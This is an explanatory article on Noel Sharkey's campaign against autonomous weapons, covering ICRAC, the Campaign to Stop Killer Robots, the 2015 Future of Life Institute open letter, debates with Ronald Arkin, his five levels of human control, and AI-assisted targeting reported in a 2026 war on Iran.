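# Noel Sharkey, the 2015 Open Letter on Autonomous Weapons and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

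## How Sharkey came to campaign against autonomous weapons

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has publicly warned since 2007 against weapons that choose their own targets. In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars unrelated to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). ICRAC then helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that launched in London in April 2013 and is now called Stop Killer Robots. Sharkey was one of its first spokespeople. In July 2015 he and thousands of others signed an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons, hosted by the US-based Future of Life Institute (FLI).

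### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Sharkey gave almost the same definition to a House of Lords inquiry in June 2023 and credited it to the United States. According to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he is most concerned with the "delegation of the decision to kill". A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and fires the missile is therefore not an autonomous weapon, however far away the pilot sits. The 2015 letter also excludes such drones, along with cruise missiles for which people make the targeting decisions.

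Sharkey accepts the use of MANTIS, a German system that shoots down incoming mortar shells. He groups it with the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as weapons that "sense and react to military objects", and he thinks soldiers need the protection. But he had read in the manufacturer's small print that MANTIS could also work out where a mortar round came from. If it then fired on that spot by itself, without anyone checking whether the mortar stood in the middle of a village, he would consider it an autonomous weapon, even though the hardware would hardly differ.

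Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law, gave evidence at the same hearing but defined autonomous weapons differently. He counts any system whose sensors determine when and where it applies force, which includes missile defence. He does not want to ban missile defence, because its operators keep it under effective control. He and his ally Sharkey therefore agree more about what to ban than about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Both hesitate over loitering munitions, flying bombs that circle an area until they find a target. Sharkey calls them "cusp" weapons and says that some home in on radar on the assumption that it serves an anti-aircraft battery, when it could be on a hospital roof.

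When the peers asked for examples of autonomous weapons already in use, Sharkey said the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was "apparently fully autonomous". He added that he had not tested it and had no real evidence about the trials he believed had taken place.

States have not settled the definition either. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on them in 2016. Although the GGE went through its draft text several times in 2025, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, still found no consensus definition. Individual words are also in dispute. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for "lethal"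 to be deleted and worried that "identify" could narrow the range of weapons the rules would cover.

### From robotics research to a public warning

Sharkey came to the subject late in a long research career. He had worked on AI, machine learning and robotics at Yale and Stanford, then at Essex, Exeter and Sheffield. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's profile *Noel Sharkey* dates his work on the ethics of robot applications to 2006. At Sheffield he was also professor of public engagement, and from 2004 to 2010 he had a media fellowship from the EPSRC, the British research council for engineering. He was a judge on the BBC's *Robot Wars* as well. This public experience probably left him better placed than most academics in the field to get a warning into the newspapers.

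Sharkey's first warning about armed robots appeared in the *Guardian* in August 2007 under the headline "Robot wars are a reality". He explained two years later, in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), that he had sought press attention because armed forces had begun to use unmanned vehicles for killing as well as for surveillance. In February 2008 he made his case to a military audience in a keynote address at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Times Higher Education reported that he feared an international robot arms race and thought falling prices and ready-made parts would put such weapons within reach of terrorists. He asked only that the international community assess the risks "now".

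Sharkey's early proposal, which he described to Scientific American, was a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the international rules of war. He did not object to autonomy itself, and thought it quite realistic for unmonitored vehicles to carry supplies. Such a ban would lapse if engineers found a way for the weapons to tell friend from foe. The position he helped to write the following year did not include this condition.

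### Four academics found ICRAC

Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded ICRAC in Sheffield in September 2009. Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher in Dortmund, had studied how to control new military technologies before armies adopt them and how to verify disarmament agreements. Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, had worked on neural networks and robot vision. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, had already supplied one of the standard arguments of the debate. In Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), he reasoned that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, that for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon there is no such person, and that using one is therefore unethical. (Sparrow's list of autonomous systems already in service included cruise missiles, which shows how loosely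 people still used the term.)

The founders' first public text, ICRAC's short *Mission Statement* (2009), called on the international community to begin discussing an arms control regime for military robots. It proposed that the international community consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems outright, since "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The founders also wanted states to discuss limits on the range and armament of remotely operated systems, bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robot space weapons, and the risk that robots would make it easier to start a war.

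ICRAC worked this out in more detail at a workshop in Berlin in the autumn of 2010. According to Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots* (2010), the workshop was intended as a first systematic study of how to design and promote arms control for armed robots. A majority of the participants voted for a longer statement. They wanted to cap the number, range, payload and endurance of remotely operated armed vehicles, and they extended the rule against machine decisions to cover force that injures or incapacitates. They allowed exceptions where automation in weapons was long customary or where people needed it for protection against immediate threats. ICRAC recorded disagreement about the wording and the underlying ethics and strategy, and noted that some participants could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed the statement.

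A group that size could not have pushed governments into talks by itself. When an independent UN expert raised the issue in 2010, states barely responded. The humanitarian organisations that took it up in 2012 had already won treaties against landmines and cluster munitions and knew how to campaign for another. But field researchers could document the casualties of those weapons, while fully autonomous weapons were still mostly a prospect. The argument depended on what machines could and could not do, and governments had more reason to listen to a professor of robotics on that subject than to a human rights lawyer.

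There is some evidence that ICRAC's ideas influenced others. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on lethal autonomous robots and recommended a moratorium on their development, which was less than ICRAC had asked for. Heyns drew heavily on Asaro's research and ICRAC's agenda, according to Robohub's *Meet the man behind the push to ban killer robots* (2013). That piece introduces an interview with Asaro, so it may overstate the influence.

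Sharkey chaired ICRAC while the Campaign took shape, and in June 2023 he still described himself to the Lords as ICRAC's chairman. ICRAC now lists Asaro as chair and Sharkey as emeritus chair.

### The Campaign launches in London

In March 2012 Article 36 became the first NGO to call for a ban. On 19 October that year representatives of seven organisations met in New York and set up the Campaign. A month later Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first long NGO report on the subject.

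The public launch followed in London on 22 and 23 April 2013. About 60 campaigners from around 30 organisations spent the first day planning. On the second, according to Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013), the organisers held a press conference, sent a talking robot called David Wreckham into Parliament Square to hand out bumper stickers, and delivered a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron. They then briefed members of both houses of Parliament. Lord West, a retired admiral, told them he found the idea of AI choosing targets "quite abhorrent".

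A steering committee of nine NGOs ran the coalition. Five were international: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The other four were national groups: Article 36, Association for Aid and Relief Japan, Mines Action Canada and the Dutch organisation IKV Pax Christi. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator. The coalition has since grown to more than 270 organisations, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*.

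In *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a complete, pre-emptive ban on developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. They gave four main grounds: machines lack the judgement that the laws of war require, nobody would clearly be accountable for what the machines did, rival states would race to build them, and governments that risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily.

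This was narrower than ICRAC's 2010 programme. It left out the caps on remotely piloted vehicles and the provisions on space and nuclear weapons. The narrowing made political sense because several armed forces already relied on drones and would have fought any limit on them, whereas a weapon that nobody had yet fielded had fewer defenders. At the parliamentary briefing Lord Harris, another peer, stressed that drones and fully autonomous weapons must be kept apart. But the Campaign had to keep explaining the difference, and its whole case now depended on the definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

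Explaining the difference was a large part of Sharkey's job. He was the only roboticist among the Campaign's five principal spokespeople. The others were Steve Goose and Wareham of Human Rights Watch, Thomas Nash of Article 36, and Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. Altmann and Asaro appeared on a separate list of technical experts, but Sharkey's role was also to discuss the technology the Campaign wanted to prohibit and its ethical implications.

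At the campaign's launch, Sharkey described killer robots as computer-directed weapons that, once launched, could identify and attack targets with no more human involvement, not as "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". He called their use against an adaptive enemy "a grave military error", because opponents can hack, jam, spoof or simply fool a computer. Williams had spoken of a moral line, but even an officer with no interest in one might take Sharkey's argument seriously, and he seems to have had such listeners in mind. Many military officials had mixed feelings about these weapons, he said in Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*.

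### The Scientists' Call

ICRAC also recruited scientists to support the ban. In November 2012, before the Campaign launched, Sauer (2012) posted *The Scientists' Call* online for ICRAC, addressing it to computer scientists, engineers, AI experts and roboticists. By April 2013, Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) was directing readers to it as a way to support the cause.

The signatories called for a ban on developing and deploying weapons "in which the decision to apply violent force is made autonomously". They gave three reasons. First, such weapons could blur human responsibility for the use of force. Second, there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately, grasp a situation or judge proportionate force, or that they would be able to in the foreseeable future. Third, devices running complex algorithms might interact unpredictably and start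 or escalate a conflict. The second reason puts the burden of proof on the builders. It is also the one that technical progress could most easily undermine, but the closing line does not depend on it: "Decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines."

On 16 October 2013 ICRAC announced 272 signatures from 37 countries. Sharkey (2013), in *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots*, named some of the better-known signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, one of the founders of modern machine learning; Alan Bundy of Edinburgh; and James Hendler, a former chief scientist of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At its launch the Campaign had named the United States, China, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom among the states moving towards fully autonomous weapons. Scientists from all of these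 except China and Russia signed.

Sharkey also wrote an article asking engineers to sign, which Stop Killer Robots quotes in *Say no to killer robots*. He explained that he turned to engineers because they know "just how limited machines can be" at judging whom to kill and when. He was asking them to speak from their experience of building such systems and seeing them fail.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech disagreed, arguing that autonomous weapons, "if done properly", might follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, partly because a robot feels neither fear nor anger. Sarah Knuckey, a lawyer who sometimes advised ICRAC, acknowledged in Just Security's *Scientists from 37 Countries Call for Ban on Autonomous Lethal Targeting* (2013) that other critics objected to banning a technology in advance while its capabilities were uncertain. The 272 signatures established that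 a ban had serious scientific support, which the NGOs needed, but they do not measure opinion in the field because a campaigning group collected them.

In October 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots immediately cited the signatures in pressing for UN talks. Sharkey was due to speak at the United Nations in New York on 21 October and in Geneva on 13 November, the day before the CCW's annual meeting, where France was expected to propose the subject. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2014) answered Arkin by pointing to the 272 signatories. The open letter of July 2015 again asked AI researchers to support a ban. It drew many more signatures but asked only for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

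## Sharkey's case for a ban and for human control

Sharkey's *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012, gives three grounds for a ban: robots cannot tell civilians from combatants, they cannot judge whether an attack justifies the civilian deaths it will cause, and it would be unclear who was accountable for their mistakes. Elsewhere he argued that delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself, and that autonomous weapons could start wars by accident. Better AI could weaken the first ground and part of the second, but it would do much less to weaken his other arguments.

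### What better AI could change

The first ground concerns distinction, the rule in international humanitarian law (the law of war) that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and target only combatants. The rule also protects soldiers who are out of the fight (*hors de combat*) because they are wounded or have surrendered. Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to comply. Their sensors might detect a human being but reveal little else about the person. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could put into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lacked the common sense needed to interpret a battlefield. He thought robots might be capable of limited discrimination in narrow conditions within fifty years, but suspected that matching human ability might be "computationally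 intractable".

The recognition methods that militaries used at the time were crude. In *Losing control of our humanity*, Sharkey and Brehm (2014) explained that software could recognize the shape of a tank on a desert plain but had great trouble telling a tank from a truck among trees. With thermal imaging, it would be hard to tell a tank from a school bus.

This part of the argument has aged worst, because modern systems learn to recognise objects from examples and nobody has to write the definition. In the summer of 2026 a Russian drone, built to recognise propane tanks and crash into them, reportedly killed three civilians in Ukraine. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow, one of ICRAC's founders, doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen both the kind of target and the petrol station. Sharkey and Brehm had argued in 2014 that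 better recognition does not enable a machine to judge whether a target is legitimate. Recognising a propane tank, for example, does not settle whether anyone may lawfully blow it up with people nearby. Sharkey never ruled out progress on recognition, and conceded in a footnote to the 2012 article that "some black swan event" could change his scepticism.

Proportionality is the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. Sharkey divides it into an easy problem, choosing and aiming a munition to limit the damage, and a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, called bugsplat. If 200 children are in a school near the target, he wrote, the software might mean that fifty die instead of all of them.

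Attackers also have a duty of precaution, which includes rechecking a target as circumstances change. In a one-page summary from about 2014, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"*, Sharkey pointed out that a military objective can become a civilian hub without warning.

Better AI would help with the easy problem and probably with precaution. On the hard problem, Sharkey argued that a computer has nothing to calculate because military advantage is not a quantity. This argument was more convincing in 2012, when he could liken a program to a knitting pattern with every step written out. Language models now produce qualitative judgements that nobody has turned into explicit rules, and researchers could compare those judgements with the decisions of experienced commanders. The comparison would not affect his further claim that a responsible human being ought to make the decision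 even if a machine would make the same one.

### What better AI would leave in place

If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills a family, the person to blame might be the commander who sent it, the programmer of the mission, the manufacturer, or one of the officials who chose to deploy it, and any of them could claim that someone had tampered with the device. Sharkey thought it unfair to blame the commander by default. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had argued that trials after the event are only one way to enforce the law of war, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would save lives. Sharkey replied that many more civilians could be in danger if nobody was accountable. Lawmakers could do more than engineers about the lack of accountability, for example by making commanders legally responsible for whatever their weapons do. The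 objection would then be that this is unfair, since a commander might go to prison for something nobody could have foreseen.

Of Sharkey's premises, the moral one depends least on the limits of current technology. In his summary, he describes delegating the decision to kill as crossing "a fundamental moral line" and appeals to the Martens clause, a passage in the law of war under which people not covered by a specific treaty rule are still protected by "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon.

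This premise is in some tension with Sharkey's view of robots. He insists that they have no agency and compares them to thermostats and washing machines. But if a robot decides nothing, it is hard to see how anyone could delegate a decision to it. Sparrow's *Robots and respect*, which argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, faces a similar difficulty. Sparrow acknowledged that the strongest form of his argument requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the objection rests on conventions about what respect demands. Sharkey's best answer is probably that the wrong lies in killing someone without any person having considered whether that individual should die.

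Sharkey's security argument develops the Scientists' Call's warning about unpredictable interactions between autonomous weapons. Each side keeps its combat software secret, so neither can test how the two will behave together. Better AI might make each weapon more reliable on its own, but it would not give either side access to the other's code. Sharkey also shared the Campaign's fear that governments would go to war more readily. In his contribution to *Autonomous weapon systems*, the report of a Red Cross expert meeting in March 2014, he adds that new weapons spread quickly and that rivals develop counter-weapons, so any advantage would be brief. The 2015 letter gave this arms-race worry more prominence.

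### Arkin's case for research before a ban

Ronald Arkin, who opposed the Scientists' Call, bases his argument on how badly people behave in war. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, first published in 2013, he attributes war crimes to causes such as revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders, contempt for the enemy and pleasure in killing. He doubts that laws and training will ever end such crimes, because modern war puts soldiers in conditions "under which no human being was ever designed to function", and he thinks technology might do better.

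He gives six reasons for hope:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target and accept the risk of being hit.
- Engineers can give it better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
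- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- It can watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

Arkin's standard is whether robots would obey the law of war better than soldiers do; he does not expect them to behave perfectly. If they would meet that standard, he thinks there may even be a moral duty to use them, and he points out that Human Rights Watch took a similar view of precision-guided bombs in cities. His laboratory had only a prototype that ran in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily".

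Arkin (2015), in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, also wants to limit autonomous weapons to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. They would fight alongside soldiers, in wars between states and not against insurgents, and people could override them. He favours a moratorium until researchers know whether the weapons can save civilians. In another article he accepts that if the technology cannot do this, "then indeed it should be banned". This position is close to Sharkey's early proposal of a conditional ban.

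Sharkey replied in 2012 to an earlier version of this case. Arkin's software was meant to govern a robot's use of force. Sharkey's first objection was that it left the difficult task of identifying what was in front of the weapon to other systems, which had not yet been invented. By itself, the software could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank".

His second objection was to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin had proposed to give the robot "guilt", represented in the program by a single number, $V_{guilt}$. The number rises each time the system registers an ethical violation, which it needs human input to do. If $V_{guilt} > Max_{guilt}$, then $P_{l\text{-}ethical} = \emptyset$, meaning that once the number passes a fixed threshold, the robot has no lethal actions available and stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat that cuts off the heating, and suggested "weapons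 disabler" as a more honest name. He worried that words like "guilt" and "humane" would lead politicians and officers to credit the machine with moral reasoning.

The objection to the vocabulary is fair, but it does not defeat Arkin's main claim. In Sharkey's own illustration, a care-home owner has let elderly residents freeze, and the law forces the owner to install a thermostat. The thermostat keeps the residents warmer even though it has no morals. Arkin could likewise rename his variable and still argue that the weapon would kill fewer civilians.

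Sharkey's better replies are that soldiers' failings do not show that machines would do any better, and that governments could spend the money on training and supervising soldiers. He also doubts that states would keep to Arkin's narrow missions. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), Sharkey warned of large-scale investment and mass proliferation when the two men debated in Geneva in May 2014. He therefore wants the ban before the research is finished, because a state losing a war will use whatever it has, "ready or not".

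Part of the disagreement can be tested. Independent testers could put autonomous weapons and trained soldiers through the same situations, with civilians, surrendering fighters and opponents who try to fool the sensors, and count the wrongful attacks. A third group should be soldiers whose software can warn them or block a shot but cannot fire by itself. If that group did as well as the robots, Arkin's humanitarian argument would give no reason to remove the human decision. If the robots did clearly better, Sharkey's argument from distinction would fail, though his moral objection would stand. Trials could not show whether armies would respect Arkin's limits in a real war. The record of how states use such weapons would be better evidence of that.

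### The five levels of human control

Sharkey's alternative is to keep a person in charge of each attack. This standard is usually called meaningful human control, and Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with bringing it to the centre of the debate in *Filling the Empty Box*. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derive it from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. In ICRAC's statement of April 2018, Sharkey remarked "on a pedantic note" that a weapon under such control is no longer autonomous.

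That month he explained what the control should involve in a working paper for ICRAC, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018). The paper begins with the psychology of two kinds of reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and suits routine tasks like riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slow, needs attention and breaks down under stress or time pressure. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence. For example, someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may take them for fighters loading rifles.

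One result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for information that contradicts it. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. The experiment is direct evidence of the bias, though reassigning missiles is a different task from judging whether a person is a civilian.

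Sharkey adapted his five levels from research on how people supervise machines. The table gives his wording and his 2018 verdicts.

| Level | Sharkey's wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack" | The ideal |
| 2 | "program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack" | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | "program selects target and a human must approve before attack" | Unacceptable: automation bias |
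| 4 | "program selects target and a human has restricted time to veto" | Unacceptable: no time for doubt |
| 5 | "program selects target and initiates attack without human involvement" | Unacceptable: an autonomous weapon |

A commander might be hunting a rocket launcher mounted on a lorry while a similar lorry delivers irrigation pipes to a farm at the edge of a town. At Level 1, she would watch the lorry herself, see farm workers unloading pipes and call off the attack. If she had already launched a missile, she could still divert it.

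At Level 2 the program lists three lorries, with the one carrying pipes at the top. She can compare them and reject all three, but if she is tired or busy she may just accept the first. At Level 3 she sees only the lorry with the pipes and a request for approval. The program has already presented it as a launcher, and she would have to look for evidence that it is not.

At Level 4 the program will fire in fifteen seconds unless the commander stops it. If she hesitates or is on the telephone, the farm workers die. The law of war requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, but here the attack goes ahead if she is still in doubt when the time runs out. As a real example of a hurried veto, Sharkey cites the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. At Level 5 the commander learns about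 the lorry only after the attack, if she learns about it at all.

Sharkey's position on Level 3 has changed over time. He and Brehm rejected it in February 2014, but a month later, at the Red Cross meeting, Sharkey said it "could be acceptable" with adequate time for deliberation. By 2018 he had rejected it again. These changes suggest that the time and information a person has may matter more than the level. In an ICRAC paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted his levels so that the control the law requires would depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its tasks.

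The 2018 paper ends with five conditions for meaningful human control. The commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Read literally, these conditions would rule out much ordinary artillery, because nobody can stop a shell after firing it. Waxman raised a similar problem in Geneva in 2014, warning that meaningful human control could cast doubt on many existing systems. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology goes further and argues that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets without any human oversight at the time.

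### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 tests the claim that nominal approval is not control. US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. If people then choose or approve the targets, that is Level 2 or Level 3 on Sharkey's scale.

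*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. The first figure averages out at one target every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. But former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may have been unable to keep up. Critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

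The worst known case is a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, which killed about 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to O'Connor. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The suggested causes have different implications for Sharkey's argument. A Level 1 commander with the same outdated file might also have attacked the school, but ignoring a warning because the computer had proposed the target would be automation bias.

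So the war supports Sharkey's worry without proving it. Research on soldiers does not yet settle the question. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares automation bias at the US Military Academy and among the general public, describes earlier studies of militaries as limited. The most useful evidence would be records of how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one. A high approval rate alone would not show that they were rubber-stamping, because the program's suggestions might have been good. Armed forces could test for rubber-stamping by planting false targets in exercises run at wartime speed and counting how many their officers catch.

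## What the 2015 letter said and what Sharkey did for it

NPR (2015) reported that the 2015 open letter was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Communications of the ACM (2015) named him as one of the letter's primary authors. FLI helped organise the letter, hosted it and verified the signatures. It came out on Monday 27 July, according to Fortune (2015). The next day Russell and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Sharkey signed the letter, but there is no evidence that he drafted or organised it.

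The Campaign did not write it either, although the American radio station WHYY said it had. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015), the physicist who co-founded FLI, instead named Russell and Walsh as the people who had announced the letter and wrote that FLI had "helped organize" it. The Campaign's influence does show in the letter's closing phrase, "meaningful human control", the standard that Article 36 had promoted.

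### The argument of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that AI was advanced enough for armies to deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", legal obstacles aside. Its example was armed quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) that search for people who fit certain criteria and kill them.

The letter briefly mentioned the familiar trade-off that replacing soldiers with machines spares the owner's troops but makes it easier to go to war. It said the "key question for humanity today" was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. If any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, the letter warned, a race would be "virtually inevitable". It argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no expensive or hard-to-obtain raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them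 and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

Weapons that common would sooner or later reach the black market. The signatories feared sales to terrorists, to dictators who wanted tighter control of their people, and to warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They thought autonomous weapons were ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group.

Their last reason concerned AI research itself. Most chemists and biologists don't want to build chemical or biological weapons, and they supported the treaties against them. The signatories argued that most AI researchers don't want to build AI weapons either. Russell, for one, told NPR that he found the idea of robots tracking and killing people "repulsive". The signatories feared that colleagues who built such weapons would "tarnish their field" and set off a public backlash that could deprive society of the benefits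 of AI. They concluded that governments should prevent the arms race through "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The forecast has held up fairly well. In AFP's *No sci-fi joke* (2015), Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, objected that "we are far from making killer military robots". Eleven years later Russia was reportedly flying drones that recognise a type of target and crash into it, though it is doubtful whether they are fully autonomous.

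The low cost that would let these weapons spread also makes a ban hard to verify, and the signatories don't discuss verification in the letter. Inspectors can police nuclear weapons partly because the materials are scarce and the plants that make them are large. They would have very little to look for in a quadcopter with a camera and some software, and an army might make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software.

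### Who signed

More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter when it was released, Walsh wrote that day in The Conversation. Two days later Tegmark counted over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people. By 2 August more than 2,400 researchers had signed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), which the Campaign later updated, gives totals of 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others on 15 January 2016. The total on FLI's own page has since reached 34,378 signatures, counting both groups.

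Reporters concentrated on the famous signatories: Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The researchers who signed are stronger evidence of expert support. They included at least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, as well as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. The Scientists' Call, which ICRAC had circulated in 2013, gathered 272 signatures, less than a tenth as many as the 2015 letter got from researchers alone.

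Like that earlier call, the letter does not measure opinion in the field, because nobody recorded how many researchers saw it and declined to sign. One newspaper claimed in a 2 August headline that researchers in China had been pressured not to sign. Still, the number of signatures made it hard for governments to dismiss the demand for a ban as the view of a few activists.

### Sharkey's signature and interviews

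The clearest record of Sharkey's part in the letter is a story published on the day of its release by the technology site CNET. Westaway (2015), *Ban autonomous weapons, urge AI experts including Hawking, Musk and Wozniak*, reported that Sharkey had "signed his name to this latest petition". The story also quotes him at some length, but CNET had interviewed him "a few weeks ago", before the letter came out, and his remarks were about autonomous weapons in general. He said that real ones would look like tanks, ships and jet fighters, and that the Campaign's aim was "to prevent the kill decision being given to a machine".

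Three days later, Martindale repeated these quotations in the Digital Trends article *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak call for autonomous weapon ban* and noted that Sharkey had spoken to CNET before signing. The quotations came from the same interview, so they do not count as a second statement.

Sharkey did speak to the press after the release. *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015), a list compiled for the Campaign by Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, includes two BBC interviews with Sharkey on 28 July, the day of the presentation. One was on Radio 4. The other is listed as *Newshour*, a radio programme, but its link leads to the television programme *Newsnight*. The list doesn't describe what he said in either interview. Given the date, the letter likely prompted them, and he may well have defended it.

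The following week, Hall (2015) interviewed Sharkey for *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger*, an article for the American broadcaster PBS that opened with the letter. His published quotations are about hardware. He explained how a crew flies an ordinary drone and called the X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft, "something Batman would fly".

There is therefore little evidence of Sharkey promoting the letter. He signed it and appeared in two broadcasts on the day it came out, but the quotations from him are about other things. Even the Campaign left him out when it named notable signatories. He was not an obvious choice, because he had been a Campaign spokesperson since 2013 and his support was not news. A letter from Russell and Walsh could show that AI researchers outside the Campaign agreed with it.

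### Where the letter departed from Sharkey's position

The letter omits Sharkey's arguments about distinction, proportionality and accountability, as well as his moral objection to delegating the decision to kill. It overlaps with his case only on security.

Better recognition weakens Sharkey's argument from distinction but strengthens the letter's arms-race argument, because a drone that can reliably pick one face out of a crowd is a better tool for an assassin. But fear of proliferation gives no reason to object to an autonomous weapon that only one careful army owns and never loses, while Sharkey would still object to it.

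The other difference is that the letter covers only "offensive" weapons, while Sharkey's definition draws no line between attack and defence, though he accepts systems like MANTIS that shoot down incoming shells. Russell had a similar exception in mind. He told Communications of the ACM that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, "as they don't kill anyone". That is too optimistic, since the Patriot system that killed three aircrew in the Iraq war is a defence against missiles.

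A treaty that banned only offensive weapons might not cover an example Russell himself gave. He told NPR about sentry robots in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, which can track a person from two miles away and kill accurately with a rifle. In one mode a human must approve the shot, "but if you flip the switch, it's in automatic mode". A sentry guarding a border is a defensive weapon in the ordinary sense, so South Korea could argue that such a treaty would allow it to use the automatic mode.

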